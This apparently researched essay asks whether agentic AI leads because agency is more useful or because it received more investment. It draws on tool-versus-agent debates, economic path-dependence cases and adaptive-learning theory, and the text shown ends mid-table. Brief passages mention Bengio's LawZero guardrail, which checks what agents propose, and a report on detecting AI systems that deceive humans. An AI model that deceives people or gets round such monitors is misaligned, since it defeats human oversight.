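# Is agentic AI ahead because agency is more useful, or because it has received more investment?

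## What are the two explanations for agentic AI's lead?

Agentic AI chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each action to choose the next. An example is a program that edits code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. Non-agentic AI returns a prediction, an answer or a recommendation, and leaves every action to a person or to fixed software. An example is a classifier that estimates whether a molecule would work as a drug and leaves the trials to doctors.

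Agents now attract most of the commercial attention in AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act by themselves across almost every task a person can do. One explanation for agentic AI's lead is that agents are more useful. The other is that they have received more money, computing power, data and talent, and that non-agentic AI would have kept up if it had received the same support. Both can be partly true, so the question is how much of the lead each explains.

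The term "agentic AI" has no settled definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that there was no clear legal definition at the end of 2025. It cites Singapore's working definition, which covers systems that plan across several steps to reach a specified objective. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but does count a system that takes a research question, searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings. Such examples date quickly, because a chatbot becomes an agent once its developer gives it a search tool and lets it keep working.

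### Tools and agents

The distinction owes much to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique from 2012. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by such things as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. A self-driving car makes a similar calculation and then drives the route. (The car came later. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in an exchange of e-mails, got only as far as Karnofsky's remark that Google Maps "doesn't drive your car"; the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, added the self-driving car.)

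Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then tells the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can run the same software either way. For example, Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky thought that most or all modern software allowed this separation, and he expected very advanced AI to allow it too. He thought such an AI tool would be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

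Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had already objected in their correspondence that someone can write a trivial "master" program that asks the tool for the best next action, carries it out, and asks again. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own non-agentic design could be used the same way, by a user who asks it how to achieve a goal and keeps feeding it the results of each step. So agentic and non-agentic AI can share most of their machinery, and money spent on better prediction may also improve agents.

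A system designed to be non-agentic can also be hard to classify. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, describes a predictor that never searches the web or uses a tool itself. Separate, auditable code does both, and a guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky. The design fits the definition of non-agentic AI because fixed software takes the actions, but a sceptic could still call the predictor, code and guardrail together an agent.

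### Three senses of agency

People call a system agentic because its model was trained by reward, because it is used in a loop, or because it is permitted to act without approval. An argument that works for one of these senses may fail for another. In training by reward, known as reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward the results of the model's own actions, usually after pretraining it to predict a large fixed body of data. Running in a loop is the sense closest to the definition of agentic AI above. The other two often accompany it in commercial products, but they don't have to.

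When developers tune a chatbot on human ratings of its answers, they are training it by reward. The chatbot can still answer one question and stop, leaving the user to decide what to do with the answer.

A system can also run in a loop without reward training. Bengio and colleagues point out that a language model pretrained only to model human text can serve as an agent if software writes a goal into its input at each turn and takes its output as the next action. If the software also asks a person to confirm every step, the system still runs in a loop but has no permission to act alone.

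The best example of acting without approval is a script that checks the status of servers and sends an e-mail under certain conditions, described by a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the critique. Nobody trained the script, and it does not use the result of sending one message to decide what to do next.

| Example | Trained by reward | Runs in a loop | Acts without approval |
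|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tuned on ratings, answering one question | Yes | No | No |
| Pretrained model in a loop, with a person confirming each step | No | Yes | No |
| Server script that sends e-mail | No | No | Yes |

Developers can change how much approval an agent needs without changing anything else. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent with a fixed model, tools and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then change only the user's role, through five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is a consultant, the agent makes the plan and does the reading, and asks the user for preferences and direction. They conclude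 that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is.

This matters because most evidence bears on only one or two of the senses. Gwern cites YouTube's switch from a model that predicted the next video to one trained with REINFORCE, an RL algorithm. If the switch improved the product, that supports training by reward. It has little bearing on whether software should act without approval, since viewers can still ignore a recommendation. A high price for software that works unsupervised through the night would be evidence about loops and approval, but not about how developers should have trained the model.

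### Who holds which view

Gwern is the clearest advocate of an intrinsic advantage, meaning the part of agentic AI's lead that would remain if investment were equal. Gwern argues that agents act better than tools because no human slows them down, and think better because they can choose what to compute and which data to learn from. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, but accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may delay this. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives a simpler version of the explanation, that laboratories make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

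In the other camp, Bengio and colleagues argue that non-agentic AI deserves effort that now goes to agents. They propose a design called Scientist AI, which explains data and estimates probabilities without goals of its own. Their main reason is safety, and they claim that such a system could deliver many of AI's benefits, not that it would match agents at every task. Their case also bears on investment, because the design builds on neural methods of probabilistic inference that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet explored at the scale of today's frontier models. If they are right, the current performance of such systems is a poor guide to what they could do.

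They also concede that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more agentic systems. Gwern could cite this as evidence that agents are more useful, since it is unclear why competition would favor them otherwise. One possible reply is that competition rewards whatever is profitable soonest given what companies already know how to build, which can differ from what would be most profitable after a decade of equal effort on both kinds of system.

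In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. Because tools were already the norm, anyone who attributes agentic AI's lead to investment has to explain why investment shifted to agents.

### Where non-agentic AI lags

The lag is clearest in tasks where a person has to act on the machine's advice quickly or repeatedly. Gwern notes that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each high-frequency trading decision, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, human partners long added a good deal by choosing among the programs' suggested moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Driving is an even clearer case, because someone still has to drive however good the directions are. Similarly, a chatbot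 that only answers questions leaves its user to do the searching and filtering that make up most of the work of a literature review.

In trading and chess, the tool and the agent can run the same calculation. The tool is slower because a person has to approve its output, and spending more on the calculation would not make that person faster. These cases therefore support the view that agency has an intrinsic advantage, but only from acting without approval. They are not evidence that training by reward or running in a loop produces better chess moves.

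Non-agentic AI works well when people mainly need an answer. Google Maps plans routes better than people do. Bengio and colleagues give protein folding as the best-known case in science, where a system predicts the structure and researchers do the rest of the work. They argue that experimental design could work the same way, with the AI proposing informative experiments and humans running them, but this is still a proposal. In some work, people also want to keep making the decisions themselves. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert tasks, where an agent's mistake is serious and someone has to be accountable for it.

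Both lists come from people arguing for a position, and neither is based on a test that gave the two kinds of AI equal resources. But they do show that the lag is uneven, and any explanation has to account for that.

### Splitting the gap

A little notation makes the disagreement precise. Let V_A(I) be the value of agentic AI after a cumulative investment of I, and V_N(I) the value of non-agentic AI after the same investment. Value can be anything that applies to both, such as a score on a set of tasks or what customers would pay. Agentic AI has in fact received I_A, and non-agentic AI a smaller amount, I_N. The gap that anyone can observe is V_A(I_A) − V_N(I_N). Adding and subtracting V_N(I_A), the value that non-agentic AI would have had with the agents' budget, gives:

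V_A(I_A) − V_N(I_N) = [V_A(I_A) − V_N(I_A)] + [V_N(I_A) − V_N(I_N)]

The first bracket is the intrinsic part, a comparison of the two kinds at equal investment. The second is the investment part, what non-agentic AI loses by having received less. (One can also make the comparison at the smaller budget, I_N, and will usually get a different split.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agentic AI has received 100 units of investment and is worth 80, while non-agentic AI has received 10 units and is worth 50. Suppose also that non-agentic AI would be worth 65 if it had received 100 units. Then the intrinsic part of agentic AI's 30-point lead is 80 − 65 = 15 and the investment part is 65 − 50 = 15, so each explanation accounts for half.

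The split depends on the value of 65 for V_N(100), which nobody can observe because nobody has built the system it describes. V_A(100) and V_N(10) describe existing systems and could in principle be measured. The figures below, also invented, keep the observed gap at 30 and change only V_N(100).

| Assumed V_N(100) | Intrinsic part | Investment part |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 28 | 2 |
| 65 | 15 | 15 |
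| 78 | 2 | 28 |
| 85 | −5 | 35 |

In the last row, non-agentic AI trails by 30 today, even though it would be the better technology at equal investment. The observed gap doesn't rule out this possibility.

### What each explanation predicts

If the lead is mostly intrinsic, agents should outperform non-agentic AI in matched comparisons, where both receive the same amount of some resource, and should keep doing so as that amount grows. Extra money for non-agentic AI should bring diminishing returns while its performance is still well below that of agents. Agents should also take over fields where non-agentic tools had a long head start.

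If agentic AI leads mostly because it has received more investment, agentic and non-agentic systems with similar investment should perform similarly. Non-agentic systems should do well in fields where they have received generous funding, and each new round of funding for them should narrow the gap in other fields.

Checking whether spending and performance rose together does little to show which explanation is right. Investors put money into what they expect to work, so the two would rise together under either explanation.

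### Why a funder should care

The investment part of the gap, V_N(I_A) − V_N(I_N), also equals the value a funder would gain by raising investment in non-agentic AI to the level of agentic AI. In the invented example, 90 more units of investment would add 15 units of value if V_N(100) is 65, but only 2 if it is 52.

Governments are already making this bet. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero began in 2025 with $30 million and a team of over a dozen. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. According to TRT World, Bengio said at the launch that he aimed to demonstrate the method well enough that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train it "at the same scale as the current frontier AIs", that is, to pay for V_N(I_A) in the notation above.

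After that, the outcome depends on the size of the intrinsic part. If it is small, a well-funded non-agentic system could compete with agents for customers. If it is large, customers would still prefer agents, and the funder would need either regulation that restricts agents or a use for non-agentic AI that does not depend on outselling them. Bengio suggests using it as a guardrail that checks what agents propose to do. But he also holds that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the funder would still need some idea of how far V_N would rise with more money.

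## How have economists told a better technology from one that merely got ahead?

Petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the American car industry in 1900, according to *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021). Ten years later petrol cars dominated it. Manufacturers then spent decades improving petrol cars, so a comparison of the cars on sale in 1950 would reveal little about how good an electric or steam car could have become. It would therefore be weak evidence for the common explanation that petrol cars won because they were better.

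Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of past events as well as current conditions. They have modeled how an inferior technology can win, and have tried to determine whether this happened in several real cases.

### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when two technologies both improve as more people adopt them. As users gain experience with a technology, manufacturers use that experience to build better versions for the next users. Arthur published the model in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

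In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B at once and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. An R-type's payoffs are:

- from A: a_R + r·n_A
- from B: b_R + r·n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, a_R and b_R are the payoffs before anyone has adopted either, and r is the amount each past adopter adds to a technology's payoff. The formulas for S-types are the same, with a_S, b_S and s in place of a_R, b_R and r.

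An R-type chooses B, against their natural preference, when b_R + r·n_B is greater than a_R + r·n_A. Rearranging gives the switching point:

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

In a survey of path dependence, Douglas Puffert adapts some numbers from Arthur's 1989 article. An R-type values A at 10 and B at 8, and each past adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. R-types therefore switch to B once it leads by more than (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20 adopters. For example, if 60 people have adopted A and 81 have adopted B, an R-type gets 16 from A and 16.1 from B. S-types have the reverse values, so they switch to A once it leads by more than 20.

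Until one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, everyone follows their natural preference. The two types of adopter arrive in random order, so the lead goes up or down by one each time, like a running count of heads minus tails. Sooner or later it passes 20 in one direction. After that, both types choose the leading technology because it leads, and each choice extends the lead. This is called lock-in. With these numbers, each technology has an even chance of winning, and by the standard mathematics of coin tosses the contest lasts a little over 400 adoptions on average.

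In Arthur's model, when technologies improve with use, someone who knew everybody's preferences and both payoff formulas could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. Arthur concluded that, at least in such cases, historians should not infer that a technology was superior because it won. The inference is safer where wider use makes a technology less attractive, as with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. Under those conditions, adopters in the model move towards whichever technology is behind, and the market settles at an even split.

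### A better technology that nobody develops

In the example above, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur's 1989 article also gives a case where one is, and Puffert reproduces its payoffs. All adopters in this case have the same tastes, and B starts badly but improves three times as fast as A.

| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
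| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and so chooses A. That raises A's payoff to 10.1 and leaves B's at 4, so the second adopter chooses A as well, and so does everyone after that. When 90 people have adopted A, its payoff is 19 and B's is still 4. If those 90 people had adopted B instead, B's payoff would now be 31.

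Nobody made a mistake by choosing A, even though the first 100 adopters' payoffs would add up to 1,885 if everyone chose B and only 1,495 if everyone chose A. Each of the first 30 adopters would have done worse with B than with A, and none of them had a reason to accept the lower payoff.

If adoptions count as investment, this is an extreme case of the split between intrinsic and investment advantage. A's observed lead over B is 19 − 4 = 15. The intrinsic part of that lead is 19 − 31 = −12, and the investment part is 31 − 4 = 27.

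Correcting the outcome costs more the longer a government waits. Suppose it pays each adopter just enough to make B as attractive as A. If it starts before anyone has adopted A, it must pay 6 to the first person and less to each one after, and B can compete without a subsidy once the government has spent about 63. If it waits until 90 people have adopted A, it must pay 15 to the first person and about 380 in total. A smaller total has no lasting effect. Arthur warned governments trying to keep two such technologies in balance that small subsidies would not revive the loser and large ones would drive out the winner.

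According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that the example depends on nobody owning B and nobody looking ahead. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money once B had improved. If it could not do so profitably, they argued, getting B adopted would cost more than it was worth, so the market had not failed. Puffert replies that people usually can't foresee the payoffs of a new technology. The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise wrote that Arthur's approach applies where people have limited information.

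Puffert's reply seems right for new technologies, but it makes real cases hard to identify. If nobody could tell at the time how fast B would improve, a historian will struggle to tell afterwards, because nobody developed B in the meantime.

Technologies that improve with use can also coexist. Arthur noted that if both stop improving after a while, each may keep the adopters who naturally prefer it. Sometimes two technologies suit different users. In cotton spinning, the older mule was less efficient than the ring-frame but could handle a wider range of cotton grades. Manufacturers had access to different grades, and the two machines shared the market until the 1920s.

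### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes chose the layout in 1873, partly to stop his typewriter's bars from jamming, but that design of typewriter soon went out of use. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists trained on them, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes David's conclusion that competition drove the industry to standardise prematurely.

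QWERTY's dominance was a costly mistake only if a better keyboard existed. The usual candidate is the Dvorak layout from the 1930s, which Arthur described as reportedly 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that David's evidence for a dramatic advantage came from dubious experiments. The experiments they trusted more implied that retraining a QWERTY typist on Dvorak would never pay, and the ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most.

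The retraining result shows only that switching now isn't worthwhile for typists who have already spent a long time learning QWERTY, and David could accept that. The ergonomic figure is closer to what typists would have gained if everyone had learned Dvorak from the start. Even that figure is small, so QWERTY is a poor example of an expensive mistake, although introductions such as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still use it as one.

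Why QWERTY won is a separate, open question. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that typists using other keyboards won well-known typing contests, and that manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. But Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was taking over. QWERTY may have got ahead by luck and still have been little worse for typists than its rivals.

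A keyboard is also an unusually easy case. Unlike an electric car from 1905, the Dvorak layout was a finished design in the 1930s, so researchers could test it directly.

### Electric and petrol cars

Taalbi and Nielsen tested whether petrol cars won in the United States because electricity arrived too late. They collected data on more than 36,000 passenger car models. Anthropocene Magazine's *Why did gasoline cars come to dominate the road* (2021) reports that these models date from 1895 to 1942, and that the researchers matched them to local roads, petrol supply and electricity. They modelled how these conditions affected manufacturers' choice between electric and petrol cars. Taalbi told RNZ (2025) that manufacturers chose petrol cars where there was no electric grid and electric cars where there was one.

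Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which electricity grids spread at a similar pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. They report in Scientific American that, in the simulations, this was enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in metropolitan areas.

The study's strength is that electricity came late for reasons that had little to do with cars. Private utilities could not profit from supplying households, and most American homes had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s. The federal government did not offer loans for rural electrification until the New Deal, decades too late to help electric car makers. Still, the places that got electricity early were probably different in other ways. City drivers, for example, made shorter trips and may have wanted electric cars for that reason too. Data on roads can account for some of these differences, but probably not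 all.

Taalbi told RNZ that if electrification had started 15 years earlier, almost all manufacturers would have chosen electric cars, especially in the large cities. He is more cautious in ECD Online's *Why were early electric cars market failures*, where he says that electric cars were slow, petrol cars were better for touring, and the most likely outcome was a mixture, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for long trips. On this account, petrol had an intrinsic advantage for some journeys, but it won almost completely because electric cars lacked infrastructure.

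The simulation models which cars manufacturers would have chosen to make. It does not show how good electric cars would have become if they had received the decades of engineering that petrol cars did.

### Clean and dirty car patents

A century later, researchers could observe the investment itself. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) counted patents for "clean" cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and "dirty" ones (with internal combustion engines). To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005. Their main analysis follows 3,412 firms and individuals from 1986 to 2005.

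Economists wanted to know what happens when something outside the car industry makes research on cleaner cars more profitable. Higher fuel prices do this by making electric cars more attractive to buyers. Oil prices are much the same everywhere, so most of the differences in fuel prices between countries over time come from taxes, which governments don't set according to one firm's progress on batteries.

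Each firm also faces its own fuel price, depending on where it sells. Aghion and colleagues estimated this price by averaging fuel prices across countries, weighted by where the firm patented between 1965 and 1985. If a firm had 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices got a weight of two-thirds and German prices one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Because the weights were based on patents from before 1986, a firm's later research could not affect them.

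To measure path dependence, they added up each firm's past patents of both kinds, discounting older ones by 20% a year. They did the same for other firms' patents in the countries where the firm's inventors worked. The table shows the estimated effect of a 10% increase in each factor, holding the others fixed.

| 10% increase in | New clean patents | New dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +10% | −6% |
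| Firm's own past clean patents | +3% | about 0 |
| Firm's own past dirty patents | +1% | +6% |
| Other firms' clean patents | +3% | −1% |
| Other firms' dirty patents | −2% | +2% |

Firms thus tend to continue with what they have done before, and with what inventors around them are doing. A history of dirty patents raises a firm's future dirty patenting about four times as much as it raises its clean patenting. The results on past patents are fairly stable across statistical methods. The effect of fuel prices on clean patents is less stable, since one alternative method gave a much smaller effect that could easily be zero. Aghion and colleagues distrust that method here because it assumes that a firm's past patents don't influence its later ones, which contradicts their findings.

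They also simulated the future from 2005 onwards. If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean patents would catch up with the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent price rise of 10%, it would still not catch up until after 2030, but with a rise of 40% it would do so in 2020. They then repeated the simulation with the effects of past patents frozen at their 2005 level. The gap between clean and dirty patents was narrower, but the 40% price rise also did much less to close it. Path dependence therefore helps the leading technology stay ahead, but it also amplifies the effect of a price rise large enough to redirect innovation.

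Unlike fuel prices, government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, which surprised Aghion and colleagues. They attribute this to most of the money going into energy efficiency. The subsidies did increase patents for more efficient petrol and diesel engines. A funder who wants to help the lagging technology could likewise end up paying for work that mainly improves the leader.

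Of the three cases, this one provides the best evidence that a lead in investment sustains itself. It is weaker evidence about which technology is better, because patent counts measure research activity, not the quality of the resulting cars. Parity in the simulations means equal stocks of patents, and Aghion and colleagues have to assume that equal stocks correspond to equally productive technologies.

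### Methods that carry over

Drawing on these studies, researchers could compare other technologies in four ways. The most convincing is to find an outside shock, an event that changes investment in one technology for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. Researchers need to know when the shock happened and which firms or places it affected most. They also need investment and performance figures for both technologies, from before the shock until long enough afterwards for research to produce results.

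A shock to one technology can also change its rival. Dustmann and Zhang (2025), in *Directed Technical Change Under Regulation*, studied a Chinese policy that combines credits for fuel economy with credits for new-energy vehicles. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes among those a policy affects more with changes among those it affects less. The policy made electric cars cheaper relative to petrol cars, but it also slowed improvements in fuel economy because firms could make electric cars instead. If the gap between the two technologies narrows after such a policy, part of the reason may be that the leading technology is improving more slowly.

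To simulate a counterfactual, like the one with earlier electric grids, economists need data on many places or firms that received different amounts of support, and on whatever else might explain their choices. If every American town had got electricity in the same year, Taalbi and Nielsen could not have compared towns that got it early with towns that got it late.

Researchers can also build the comparison from real places. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk, 2021) uses data on 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017 to study how charging stations affect electric car sales. To estimate what would have happened in a municipality without its first station, it uses a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other municipalities that matches that municipality's earlier record. This method needs regular data from before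 the change and enough similar places where the change did not happen.

Comparing learning rates means plotting each technology's performance against its own cumulative investment to see which improves faster. In Arthur's example, A gains 1 and B gains 3 over the first ten adoptions of each, and a straight line through those points correctly predicts that B catches up at 30 adoptions. Real learning curves bend, though, and Arthur noted that two technologies may level off at different heights, so the method needs a long record for both. It also needs performance measured in the same units and investment recorded separately for each technology. Separating the investment can be hard. Aghion and colleagues found that dirty patents also led to some clean ones, so money spent on one technology can improve the other, as may happen when agentic and non-agentic AI share a model.

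The simplest method is to test the losing technology directly, as was done with the Dvorak keyboard. This requires a working version of the loser, tasks that are fair to both technologies, and users with equal training on each. If the technology improves with use, the test also requires a version that has had comparable development, and usually there isn't one. Engineers can try to estimate how such a version would perform. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam propulsion system could weigh about the same as a conventional car's and cost no more in fuel, perhaps less. But he advises caution about such engineering claims, since the study compared a design on paper with engines that manufacturers had been improving for seventy years. To test the claim properly, someone would have had to pay to develop the steam car, much as Bengio is asking funders to do for non-agentic AI.

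## Can theory show an advantage that no investment would remove?

A mathematical proof does not require anyone to develop the losing technology first, as a fair test of the steam car would. A proof that V_A(I) is greater than V_N(I) for every level of investment I would show that agentic AI has an intrinsic advantage that no amount of investment in its rival could remove.

### The superset argument

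Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, and it then behaves as a tool. It therefore does as well as the tool when acting doesn't help, and it can do better in cases where acting is useful.

If an agent can do everything a tool can do, its best option must be at least as good as the tool's. But this compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas V_A(I) and V_N(I) are the values of the systems that developers can build with a budget of I. The argument extends to those systems only if the agent learns when not to act and costs no more to train and run than the tool.

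Gwern accepts a version of the first condition. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless, and enough time left to make up for what it loses by exploring. Suppose a system can earn 1 point a round by giving advice. It can instead press one of 1,000 buttons, of which one earns 3 points every time and the others earn nothing. The first press has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the good button, which would add 2 points in every remaining round. Otherwise, the system loses the 1 point it would have earned by giving advice. With 5,000 rounds left, that chance is worth 10 points on average, so pressing is worthwhile. With 400 rounds left, it is worth only 0.8 points, so the best agent presses nothing and ties with the tool. An agent that doesn't know these numbers and presses buttons to discover them will, on average, do worse than the tool over those 400 rounds.

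Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, studied the penalty learners face for not knowing in advance how complex a problem is. For learners with labelled data, the penalty grows logarithmically. For learners whose every action counts while they are still learning, Zhu proved that it is polynomial. (The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, while its square root is 1,000.) The penalty is modest again if the learner only has to name the best action at the end and mistakes along the way don't count. Zhu did not analyse the choice between acting and advising, but the results suggest that an agent could learn when not to act with a fairly small penalty in a simulator and a much larger one on the job.

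As for the second condition, Gwern concedes that agents are harder to implement, can need much more computing power to train, and may need more data or less. Gwern claims that they end up better, by a margin that probably grows with computing power and data. If so, tools could still be better at small budgets. Agents would then resemble technology B in Arthur's example, which starts badly and improves faster. The superset argument is sound about which approach ends up better, but it does not show that today's budgets are large enough for agents to have overtaken tools.

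### What adaptive choice is worth

The superset argument is also consistent with a tie, so it doesn't show how much acting helps. The clearest gain comes from adaptive choice, using the result of one step to choose the next.

Suppose the latest of a program's 1,024 successive versions has a bug, and an engineer wants to find the version where it first appeared. A test of version 512 shows which half contains the answer, a test in the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and after 10 tests only one version is left, because 2^10 = 1,024. If the engineer must choose all the tests in advance, 10 evenly spaced ones still leave about 93 candidates, and being certain of the answer requires testing every version from 1 to 1,023. If version 700 goes untested, the other tests can't show whether the bug began in version 700 or 701.

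This is a standard example in active learning, where a learner chooses which examples a person should label. In *Activized Learning* (2011), binary search needs only log₂(m) + 1 labels to match the accuracy that any ordinary learner gets from m labelled examples. According to Zhu, reaching an error rate of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε when the examples are chosen at random, but only about log(1/ε) with binary search. Halving the error therefore doubles the number of labels needed with random examples, but adds only one label with binary search.

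Adapting can also prevent losses during learning. In a trial of two treatments, one might cure 60% of patients and the other 50%. If doctors split 10,000 patients evenly, they lose 500 cures compared with giving everyone the better treatment, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of patients. An adaptive trial moves patients towards whichever treatment is doing better. Researchers call this a bandit problem, and the benchmark Zhu gives for a good adaptive method is a loss that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Each patient is a round here, so a trial that met the benchmark would lose only about twice as many cures with four times as many patients.

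### Where adapting gains little

These savings depend on what each test can reveal. The engineer needs about a thousand fixed tests only because each test checks a single version. If the engineer could ask someone who knew the answer about each binary digit of the version's number, such as whether the number is odd, 10 questions fixed in advance would be enough.

A different kind of bug can also remove most of the gain. Suppose that one version is faulty and all the others, earlier and later, work. A successful test then rules out only the version tested, so the engineer can't tell whether to look earlier or later. Choosing tests one by one lets the engineer stop early with luck, but the worst case is still 1,023 tests. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) describes a general result of this kind from 2005. When the positive examples lie in a single interval that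 could be anywhere, choosing adaptively which examples to label is essentially no better in the worst case than choosing them at random. The same is true of most nontrivial problems that learning theorists care about, although adapting can still help with some of them if the data are well behaved.

The learner can restore the gain by asking a better kind of question. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) lets the learner ask for a counterexample to its current guess. When the target is an interval, this can be exponentially more powerful than asking for labels. In the software case, a counterexample to "every version works" would identify the faulty version immediately.

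Unreliable answers reduce the gain too. According to Zhu, active learning offers no improvement over passive learning in the worst case when labels are noisy enough. But Hanneke and Yang proved that under one standard model of noise, active learning eventually needs fewer labels for a broad range of problems, except at the model's extreme settings. Zhu also showed that letting the classifier abstain when it is uncertain, for instance by leaving a high-risk medical decision to a doctor, restores exponential savings in labels.

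In optimisation, researchers measure the value of adapting by the adaptivity gap. For a given class of problems, this is the largest ratio between what the best adaptive plan achieves and what the best fixed plan achieves. The gap is at least 1 by the superset argument, since fixed plans are a special case of adaptive ones, as *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) notes. For one class of problems with diminishing returns, such as placing sensors that may fail, the gap is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The best fixed plan for these problems therefore achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan would.

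*Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a drone that collects samples on one battery charge. Each sample has a known value but uses a random amount of energy, and if the battery runs out, the drone loses everything. The paper proves that checking the battery once during the mission can improve on never checking by a factor of at most 1.69. For checking after every sample, the largest possible improvement is a factor somewhere between 2 and 8.47.

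In other problems, the gap between adaptive and fixed plans has no limit. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs cases where the best adaptive plan's reward grows in proportion to L, a measure of the problem's size, while every fixed plan's reward is at most proportional to 1/L. The gap also depends on the goal. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) reports a small constant gap when the goal is to get as much as possible from limited resources, but when the goal is to cover everything with as few resources as possible, the gap can grow almost in proportion to the number of available steps. By analogy, adapting should matter more for jobs that are worthless until finished, such as repairing a program, than for jobs where a partial result is useful.

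### Adapting with a person in the loop

None of these results depends on who carries out the steps. The engineer can ask a tool which version to test, run the test, type in the result and ask again, and this also takes 10 tests. The tool is still non-agentic because it only recommends. If the tool had to give all its advice at once, the engineer would need 1,023 tests, but few people would use a tool that way, so the fair comparison is between an agent and a tool whose user keeps coming back to it.

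The theorems therefore support only one of the three senses of agency, running in a loop. The loop can include a person, so the theorems give no reason to let a system act without approval. They also give no reason to train a system by reward, since binary search is a simple rule that needs no training.

Gwern would reply that agents also think better. Much of the essay's evidence for this concerns choices inside a model or its training, such as attention mechanisms, which let a neural network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. Gwern's examples include the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. But a system that makes such choices can still return an answer and leave every action to its user, so non-agentic AI can also have this advantage of adaptive computation.

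The difference between the agent and the well-used tool is the cost of the human steps. Suppose, with invented prices, that each test costs $1 and the engineer's time to run a batch of tests and report the results costs $10. The tool can save some of that time by recommending several tests at once. The table shows the fewest tests needed to guarantee finding the bug in a given number of batches.

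| Batches | Tests | Cost of tests | Cost of engineer's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
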